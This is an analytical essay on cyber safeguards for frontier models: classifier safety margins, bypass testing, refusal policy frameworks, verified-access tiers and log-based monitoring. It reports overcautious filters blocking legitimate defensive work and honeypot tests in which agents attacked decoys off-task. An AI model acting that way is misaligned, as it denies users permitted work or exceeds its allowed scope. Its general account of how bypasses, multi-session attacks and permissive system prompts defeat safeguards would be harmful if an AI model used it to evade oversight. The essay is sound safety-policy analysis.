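The rule on finding flaws depends on what other models can do. Once a rival's widely available model can find a certain kind of flaw, requests to find that kind of flaw move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. Anthropic would then need to update its classifiers, even if Fable had not changed.

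Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, which includes many requests from the low-risk category and some from the benign category. It sets the classifier's cut-off score well below the point at which requests become worrying, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 so that it could release the model's other abilities quickly, before it had a classifier precise enough for a narrower margin.

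A wide margin also limits the damage from bypasses. Many bypasses are narrow, getting only one kind of request past the classifier. If the margin is wide, those requests will often be ones that were probably harmless anyway. The margin offers little protection against a universal bypass, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. A count of reported bypasses can therefore mislead, because some of them give an attacker almost nothing.

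Refusals and classifiers can block legitimate work. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French programmers' site Developpez.com, relays complaints from security researchers that Fable 5 blocked simple tasks such as analysing code, which they blamed on keyword filters. Anthropic describes a more elaborate system, but users who see only the block can't tell the difference. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, yet commercial filters interrupted that work at Hugging Face, so listing a category as benign doesn't guarantee that a request will get through.

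The margin also affects people outside security. paddo points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable lost the points because its cyber safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic has since adjusted the boundary, and Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though it was still more likely to block harmless work than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept the wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. This is reasonable if each missed attack could do more harm, but it means defenders have more of their legitimate work blocked on the stronger model.

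### How well the classifiers have held up

At Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered a handover in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags, and it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as hacking. The rate per request could be lower, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 1% chance of a flag, a session of five requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. The rate could also be very high for the few users who work in security, because the figure is for all users combined.

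Anthropic also reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks. In that test, the system blocked requests outright instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised attacks. Any useful filter must pass this test, but real attackers will try harder to avoid detection. The classifiers also failed to flag three of the 410 attempts on ExploitBench.

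Other tests did include attempts to get around the safeguards. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. In a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass. SC Media puts the total at about 100,000 attempts, which produced two bypasses that worked only on particular tasks.

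A thousand hours is about half a year of full-time work for one person. That is enough to discourage a casual criminal, but a well-funded group could devote far more time to a model it badly wanted to use. AISI made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief period of testing, which suggests that skilled testers may need much less time than the bounty total implies. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal bypass is probably impossible. It aims to make finding one slow and resource-intensive enough that it can detect an attacker before the bypass is widely used.

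According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing across its consumer app and two of its work products. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and about 40% for biology. A developer can always reduce blocks by raising the cut-off and missing more attacks, so the fall alone doesn't show that the classifier improved. But Anthropic also says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

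Fable 5.1 was already a fairly strong baseline for that comparison. Gray Swan, another outside tester, used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and the attacker got useful information on two, both dual-use. The improvement in Fable 5.2 would still not make flags reliable in the earlier example, because a 60% cut in false positives would leave about 40,000 wrongful flags a day for the same 99 attacks.

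Anthropic's figures cover only one developer, and others have done less well. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI tested flagship models from four developers and found universal bypasses for two models and none for the other two (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. The tests covered weapons of mass destruction as well as hacking, and the researchers stress that a model can pass them without being secure.

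If one model blocks an attacker, the attacker can try another. Unless the best-protected model has capabilities the others lack, a wide safety margin on it may mainly send attackers to those models while it refuses more requests from legitimate users.

### Judging the content or the context

Moving the cut-off changes how many requests a developer blocks, but the developer also needs a policy on which requests to block. Linder and colleagues argue that this policy should be based on the technical content of a request. Their framework ignores stated intent and rates each request on five parameters. The last column of the table gives their experts' ratings for the request to find password files in cloud storage and delete the logs.

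| Parameter | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the model carry out? | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | If the user is an attacker, how much harm could follow? | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise would the answer show? | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve someone's security? | Limited |
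| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often do honest users ask for this? | Low |

How much a model contributes to an attack depends on what the user asks it to do. Scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes minimally. Writing exploits for those vulnerabilities contributes meaningfully. If the user also asks the model to find vulnerable targets on the internet and run the exploits against them, the model is doing nearly all the work of the attack.

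Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the answer raises an attacker's chance of success, and risk indicates the harm if the attack succeeds. Benefit and frequency indicate how much defenders would lose from a refusal. Linder and colleagues add up defensive value over all users but judge the offensive danger of each answer separately, because a small fraction of attacks causes much of the total harm.

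A developer can then turn the ratings into rules. The strictest sample policy allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The cloud-storage request fails both conditions however the user introduces it, so the policy would remove the inconsistency the three models showed. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a short account of the framework, warns that a policy this strict would also block many useful defensive requests. More permissive versions use all five parameters and might allow a riskier request if defenders often need it.

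A request's content can reveal danger that the user never mentions. One of the experts' examples starts as routine maintenance of a hospital's backup power, but its last step delays the switch to emergency power unless the user's account is still active, which could kill patients. The framework also separates requests that fall under the same technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour. For example, making a program start automatically on Windows is the same technique as making one start automatically on a certain kind of Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk, simple and quite common, and the Cisco request as riskier, harder and unusual among honest users.

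The framework has practical weaknesses. Human experts assigned the ratings, and they sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required. A hosted service would need a classifier to assign them for millions of requests, and the classifier would also make errors. The framework also rates each request in isolation, so it can miss an attack that someone has divided into harmless-looking parts. Linder and colleagues give the example of an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 and attributed to a group it calls GTG-1002. They recommend adding controls that analyze many requests together.

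A more basic objection is that content alone sometimes can't show whether a request is legitimate. Anthropic holds that, for high-risk dual-use work, legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. An authorised penetration tester may need exactly the same code as a criminal. A policy based only on content must then give both the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them.

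Developers can sometimes infer part of a user's purpose from the content of a request. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. A company usually has the source code of its own products, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. This rule is easy to apply and harder to get around than one that relies on users' stated intentions. However, it lets attackers search open-source code, and it blocks defenders who need to examine a product whose maker keeps the source secret.

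Linder and colleagues object only to relying on context that nobody has checked, so the dispute is narrow. Their fifth parameter already depends on the setting. A request to write an exploit may be rare among the public but routine on a platform for security teams, so the same rules could reasonably block it for the public and allow it on the platform. They also suggest more permissive policies for users whose identity the developer has verified.

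## Access tiers for verified security workers

Anthropic and OpenAI have more permissive policies for users they have verified. A security worker applies for an access tier, the company checks their identity, and their account then gets a model that refuses less. Because the company's filter provides less protection for these accounts, the company asks for other protections in return.

### What takes the filter's place

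Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for applicants, describes what the company checks. An individual must show a physical passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. By default, members may use the model only for their own security work, mainly on their own code, products and infrastructure. An in-house attack team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

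All members must also use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier must use a kind that resists fake login pages. Anthropic is also phasing out API keys, the strings of characters that programs use to log in. Anyone who copies a key can use the account until the key expires.

An email address at a bank's domain and a matching passport are harder to produce than a typed claim to work at the bank.

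The invented security platform from the discussion of classifiers helps to show when this exchange is worth making. Suppose that a malicious request does harm *H* if it gets through, and that each wrongful block costs a legitimate user *C*. As before, *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The filter then does more good than harm only if

*H* / *C* > (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pr*).

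The right-hand side is about 1,000 on the public service and more than 70,000 on the security platform. If identity checks also kept out 90% of attackers, the platform's figure would rise to more than 700,000. Few malicious requests could do that much harm, and the developer can keep a narrow block on those few for all users.

The same formula shows why login security matters. If an attacker takes over one account on the platform and sends 1,000 malicious requests in a day, the figure drops from more than 70,000 to about 70, which would make the filter well worth having that day.

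### One model for the public and for defenders

The version of a model offered to verified defenders can be nearly identical to the public one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 at the same price. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has cyber safeguards that send suspicious requests to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 answers those requests for vetted defenders. According to Anthropic, the two perform effectively the same in sessions where Fable 5 sends nothing to the weaker model.

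Anthropic can lift the safeguards for one subject and leave the others in place. At launch, it planned to give some biology researchers the same model with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters on. Members of the Cyber Verification Program still face the biology filters.

This design lets Anthropic grant or revoke a user's access without training another model. But an attacker who breaks into a Mythos account gets the full model, restricted only by whatever blocks remain.

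Access to Mythos was very narrow at first, though Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic eventually wanted to offer models of that class widely with new safeguards. Through Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to scan their own code, and Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the project and other participants. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that these organisations are in 15 countries and in industries such as power, healthcare and communications.

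Anthropic's original Cyber Verification Program, a separate scheme, gave vetted teams reduced safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, so a team could be allowed to do offensive work but lack the best model for it. In August, the company announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it had added Mythos 5 to its own security product, Claude Security. On 6 October, it merged Glasswing and the older programme into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) explains that the tiers differ in the work they allow and the checks they require.

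| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals, including security teams, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters | Penetration-testing firms and in-house attack teams | Organisations with authority to test critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building attack detectors, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Also authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits and attack tools | Also authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
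| Still outside the tier | Penetration testing and exploit development | Attacks on critical infrastructure, the most severe techniques | Only what Anthropic prohibits in every tier |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. A team testing a power grid may therefore look for ways to damage it but may not carry them out. Anthropic also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious intent, though this will not catch attackers who hide their intent.

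The tier depends more on the applicant's work than on how important the applicant is. Running a power station doesn't qualify a company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only the Defense tier. It tells members to give each employee the lowest tier that covers their job, and warns that the classifiers will sometimes block work that a tier allows.

### OpenAI's version

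In May 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels of access under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes sample answers to a user who asks for a proof of concept for a publicly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. A proof of concept is a small program that shows that attackers can exploit a flaw. A defender might run one after installing a patch to check that the patch works.

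With default access, the system flags the chat, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 builds a deliberately vulnerable server, the proof of concept and instructions. When the user then asks it to test the exploit on a live web address, it declines and suggests ways to check the user's own systems without exploiting them. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive tier, writes a workflow for attacking the live address. The successful run it reports was on the local test server, so the example doesn't show a break-in to a live system.

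Neither request mentions who owns the target or whether the owner has agreed to a test. The answers differ because the user's access level differs, and the model has no more evidence of permission at the top level than at the bottom. OpenAI has to rely on its vetting, its monitoring and the user's promise to stay within the approved use.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly any better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less. OpenAI recommended the verified tier for most security teams, and that tier still blocked requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems.

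In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced research and attack testing. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests that show why OpenAI needed a separate model for Daybreak Red. The tests used advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around that model, which raised the rate only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 95.0%.

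Sol's own refusal training, not the filters, therefore stopped it from answering these requests. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5 by lifting safeguards, but OpenAI had to change the weights to get a comparable effect. These rates don't measure how often OpenAI obstructs ordinary defence, because the test uses requests that many people would want a public model to refuse. One request is for a tool that bypasses a Mac's protection for stored passwords.

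A more permissive model can perform worse on security tasks. In a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, and OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

The arrangement became stricter with the Astra models. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would be able to use its full power. By the end of November, OpenAI had settled on these rules:

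| Model | No special access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

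A defender with Blue approval gets a more helpful Sol but the same GPT-6.2 Astra as everyone else. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher normally has no way to reduce Astra's refusals. Anthropic is less restrictive with individuals, who can use Mythos 5.2 if they have Defense Access, though not for penetration testing. OpenAI also leaves reduced refusals off by default. An administrator has to give an employee access, and the employee then has to turn them on for the request, so an approved person doesn't use the permissive settings by accident.

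GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, addresses a risk that vetting users can't remove. A trustworthy user may give the model a legitimate task, and the model may attack something else to complete it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports the results of a honeypot test like the one OpenAI gave Astra. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the decoys in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI recorded no violations by the new model when it was given the instructions. OpenAI still limits the model to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and, by default, accepts requests from programs only if they come from networks it has approved.

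Google took a similar approach in September, when it gave vetted defenders the first access to Gemini 4 Argon, as Riley also reports.

### How much filters get in defenders' way

Developers say that their own public filters obstruct defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". This presumably means specialists' work, because Anthropic also says that anyone can use those models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. OpenAI acknowledges that the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol can block legitimate defence. When OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue and Red, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

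Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, so they have some reason to publicise a problem that their own tiers solve. Campbell and colleagues, whose study of student defenders is more independent, found that models refused more often when students said they were authorised. An access tier could remedy this because the developer checks the claim in advance.

The refusals that Hugging Face reported in July are the best-documented case from a real emergency. They slowed and inconvenienced the company, but it was able to use an open-weight model instead. A victim with no spare hardware, or nobody who could set up such a model, would have been worse off.

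An access tier would have helped Hugging Face only if it had been approved before the attack. The intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, and Anthropic aims to decide even the simplest applications within two days. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator must then turn on access for the right people. A security team that waits for an attack before applying will probably be approved too late.

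These cases and refusal rates show that filters interrupt defensive work, but not how many break-ins succeed as a result. A defender who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, try another model or do the job by hand.

### The argument for a head start

Differential access is a strategy of shaping access so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Its supporters point out that no developer can keep a capability from serious attackers for long. A state can build its own model or steal one, and other attackers can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. If the developer refuses everyone in the meantime, defenders will face the new attacks unprepared. They conclude that the developer should offer weak capabilities to everyone, stronger ones to a managed group, and the most dangerous only to a few defenders who can handle them safely. OpenAI's rules for Sol, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber roughly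 follow this pattern.

The strategy's value depends on what defenders do with their lead, which may last only a few months. If a company finds a flaw in April and customers install the patch in June, early access has protected them. But if no one has read the report by November, an attacker with a downloaded model may find the same flaw before it is patched.

According to Claims Journal, Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners.

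The record on fixing them is much weaker. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public disclosure records, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports what he found:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings that Anthropic counts | 37,966 |
| Findings in its public register | 7,349 |
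| Of those, real and not duplicates | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the confirmed flaws in the register have a recorded fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recorded 15 more fixes since September while adding nearly 12,000 findings.

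These figures are probably not very informative about Glasswing's partners. The 5,276 confirmed flaws are close to the 5,500 from Anthropic's own open-source scans, which suggests that the register mostly tracks flaws from those scans. A partner that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without reporting it to an outside maintainer. Nobody outside the programme knows how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have repaired, which is the most important number for judging it.

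For open-source software, though, the criticism is serious. In October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and it started sending unverified reports to maintainers who agreed to take them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34, and 19 of those described no actual vulnerability. Each false report takes up a maintainer's time, and many maintainers are volunteers.

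VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it could trace to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than the launch publicity implied. I would also expect a low number if defenders had found the flaws before attackers did, so I would not put much weight on it either way.

Maintainers with enough staff can fix flaws faster. Early work with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity, and Riley reports that Mozilla has already shipped fixes for many of them. Anthropic (2026) concedes that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company now offers open-source projects free regular scans and sends engineers to help some operators of critical infrastructure. Early access to a model helps defenders far more when they also get that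 kind of support.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and forged papers

Accounts in a permissive tier are worth stealing. OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic requires members of its higher tiers to turn off API keys in its developer console. If an organisation there exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses the special access until the organisation is back within the limit. This discourages people from sharing accounts with colleagues, which is probably more common than theft.

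Some of the other protections depend on the applicant's honesty. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it runs background checks, controls its own devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. A careless firm can attest to these measures and then fail to maintain them.

Insiders are harder to stop, because they pass the identity check truthfully. A penetration tester with Red Team Access may legitimately write many exploits, and one written for a private purpose will look much like the others. The developer can limit the damage by capping the number of users, keeping records and reviewing suspicious activity, but a patient insider who keeps one exploit for private use may still escape notice. However, such a person already had the skill and access to do harm without the model, so the tier may give them less uplift than it would give a novice.

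To guard against forged credentials, Anthropic asks in its guide for links to sources it can check itself, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. These are hard for an ordinary criminal to fake, but a state agency could get them without forgery by setting up a real company and hiring certified testers. Checking documents won't reveal whom that company really works for.

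Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published figures on misuse of these tiers, such as the number of stolen accounts or expelled members. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the vetting works well or the companies have failed to notice misuse. Misuse figures would be more useful than another count of vulnerabilities.

### Who gets left out

Strict checks also keep out real defenders. A small testing firm without an accreditation or a published discovery can still apply for Red Team Access, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Two talented testers who left a larger firm last month to start their own would have to wait until their registration was a year old. They could use the Defense tier until then, but it doesn't cover the testing they sell.

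Foreign organisations may be denied access because of their government. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists grounds for rejecting applicants, including their legal environment and the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government. A power company in a country on poor terms with the US needs to test its grid as much as an American one does, but it may have little chance of getting the top tier. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad.

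The poorest defenders may gain the least from access tiers. Anthropic runs a $15 million programme of credits and training for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the US, but StateScoop reports that the programme is separate from Glasswing and that the credits are for Anthropic's public models. Those models have filters that Anthropic calls conservative.

A school or small hospital might not benefit from Mythos even with access, because nobody there would have time to act on the results. It would do better to hire a security firm that has access. Anthropic allows this with separate approval if the firm's own staff run the model and give the customer only finished work. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets approved vendors build OpenAI's models into the products they sell. One vetted firm can protect hundreds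 of customers this way, which answers much of the objection about small organisations. It doesn't help independent researchers, who often find flaws that nobody paid them to look for.

### Who decides who counts as a defender

The companies set all of these rules themselves. The Next Web noted of OpenAI's August launch that the company's risk policy governs capability and does not determine who gets access. Two models at the same risk level can therefore be released to very different groups of people, depending on choices the policy doesn't cover.

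The companies have commercial reasons to favour large customers, and a defender might compete with one of their security products. OpenAI says a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access, and Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants for each tier. Anthropic also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but the new application goes back to Anthropic. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

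Government involvement provides a second opinion on the most dangerous tier, but from only one government. An independent body with members from several countries could hear appeals and check whether companies apply their rules evenly. It would also be slower, and someone would have to choose its members. For the Defense tier, where a wrong admission does less harm, it is probably better for the company to decide quickly than for a committee to decide carefully. The case for outside review is much stronger for the most dangerous tier, where a refusal can leave a country's power grid without the best available test.

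Even approved defenders depend on the developer to keep the service running. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, it also suspended Mythos 5, so partners who had passed every check lost access too. A security team that can't tolerate an interruption needs a capable open-weight model on its own machines as a backup, as Hugging Face did.

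## When a deployer hosts, configures or fine-tunes the model

A security team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines won't lose access if the developer suspends a service, but the developer can't monitor what the team does. Many organisations use an arrangement in between, renting a model through a cloud company or buying a product that another firm has built on one. The cloud company or firm is then the deployer and takes over some of the developer's work, such as recording requests, checking identities or training the model further. The safeguards depend on how well it does that work.

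### Who sees the traffic

To stop an attacker who is using a model, someone has to see the requests, work out who is sending them and cut off the account. A developer that serves its own users can do all of this itself. In other arrangements, several companies share the work.

| Arrangement | Who can inspect requests | Who can identify the person typing | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
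| Direct access | The developer | The developer, or the employer if staff share a company account | The developer |
| Cloud platform | The cloud provider, the developer or both, depending on the contract | The cloud provider's customer | The cloud provider, and sometimes the developer |
| Product built on the model | The product's maker and whoever hosts the model | The product's maker | The maker can remove one user, and the host can remove the whole product |
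| Private installation | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer |

Who can review customers' prompts and answers depends on the cloud platform, even for the same model. On Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anthropic doesn't receive customers' Fable traffic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them itself. Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the model on Microsoft's Foundry platform, and InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards there can send flagged content to Anthropic's reviewers.

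These arrangements also change quickly. When Fable 5 launched in June, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). AWS has since taken over the review. That keeps the data in one place, but it probably makes attackers who use both Bedrock and Anthropic's own app harder to spot, because each company has only part of the evidence.

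Suppose a software company offers a coding assistant to 50,000 people through one OpenAI account. OpenAI can see that a request came from the company, but not which user typed it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that the company attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a string that stands for one user, made by hashing (scrambling) their username or email address so that OpenAI doesn't learn it.

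Identifiers are optional, but if the company has not supplied them and OpenAI detects suspicious cyber activity above a set level, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation. With identifiers, it may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The other 49,999 users then keep their access. Suspension also becomes easier to use, because a host will be reluctant to shut down a large customer over one person's behaviour.

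How well an identifier works depends on the product's sign-up process, because an attacker who can open a second account with a new email address gets a new identifier. Blocking a legitimate user by mistake can be hard to correct. In its guidance for GPT-5, OpenAI warned that it would block an identifier completely after a high-confidence violation and had no way to unblock it.

The product's customers may not know which model they are using. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that any supplier can switch an existing product to a Mythos-class model overnight. A hospital that assessed its supplier's chatbot last year may now have a much stronger model on its network, with safeguards nobody there has examined.

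### Why monitoring needs stored logs

A classifier can check each request as it arrives and then discard it. This works well if one request contains everything needed to recognise an attack, but it can miss an attack spread across conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze describes a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is ordinary on its own and raises concern only when the two conversations are compared.

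A system that discards each request after handling it also cannot link repeated attempts at the same attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords a prompt hundreds of times until a version succeeds. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A log would make the burst of near-identical prompts easy to recognise.

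Attackers can also spread the work across sessions. In an operation Anthropic described in September, an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation targeted about 50 organisations, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Many business customers have contracts that rule out this kind of log. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. Banks, law firms and hospitals want this because they hold information they have promised or are legally required to keep confidential. Classifiers that run during a request still work, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually. OpenAI also makes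 these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which is fair if they keep good records but achieves little if they have no logs either.

### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

Since June, Anthropic has by default required traffic to its Mythos-class models to be retained for at least 30 days, on its own services and on cloud platforms, because it judged the models too capable for zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

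The rule mainly affected organisations with zero-retention agreements, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. To reassure these organisations, Anthropic allowed its staff to read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of reviewers would use software that prevented them from copying or exporting the text, and a tamper-proof log would record each access. Anthropic would normally delete the data after 30 days, although PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that it could keep exchanges flagged as violations for up to two years.

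Customers objected anyway. Forrester's analysts complained that the rule overrode companies' negotiated agreements and gave them no way to opt out. Microsoft sells access to Fable 5 through Foundry but restricted its own employees' use of the model, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

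Forrester notes that 30 days is also the period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggests that safety monitoring is now close to government visibility. But the order covers access to models before release, so the matching number is weak evidence that officials will read customers' prompts. A stronger objection is that any stored log can be stolen or demanded by a court, so a law firm whose data is logged outside its own systems has one more thing to protect.

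By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed much the same compromise, in which the customer stores the logs and the provider's automated systems search them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes how this works for Claude. Prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. When they find something, the customer's security team gets an alert and investigates. The alerts contain no prompts or answers, as Pogorelec reports, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. Anthropic launched a public beta in November.

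OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also sends the customer a full alert, but OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem and can decide whether to act. A customer is well placed to identify stolen credentials, because a bank's security team, for example, can quickly find out whether an employee was really at work during a suspicious session. But the customer can't be trusted to judge an alert if the person misusing the model is on its security team, or if the whole company is a front. OpenAI can suspend such a company, but it has to decide without reading what the company did, which makes a false alarm harder to recognise.

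The change is also incomplete, because Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications while it introduces the new system. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For now, some large companies have a Mythos-class model and no stored log for Anthropic or AWS to search. Deliberate misuse is less likely because these are known organisations, mostly with their own security staff. But the exemption also covers an outsider who uses an employee's stolen login.

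### Instructions, tools and optional filters

A deployer also decides how the model behaves inside its product, most easily by changing the system prompt. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, described earlier, the model refused more harmful requests with the consumer app's system prompt than with none. But if a training website's prompt states that every user is an authorised penetration tester, the model may answer questions it would otherwise decline. The developer's classifiers still provide some protection on a hosted model, but on a private installation without classifiers, such a prompt may remove most of the protection.

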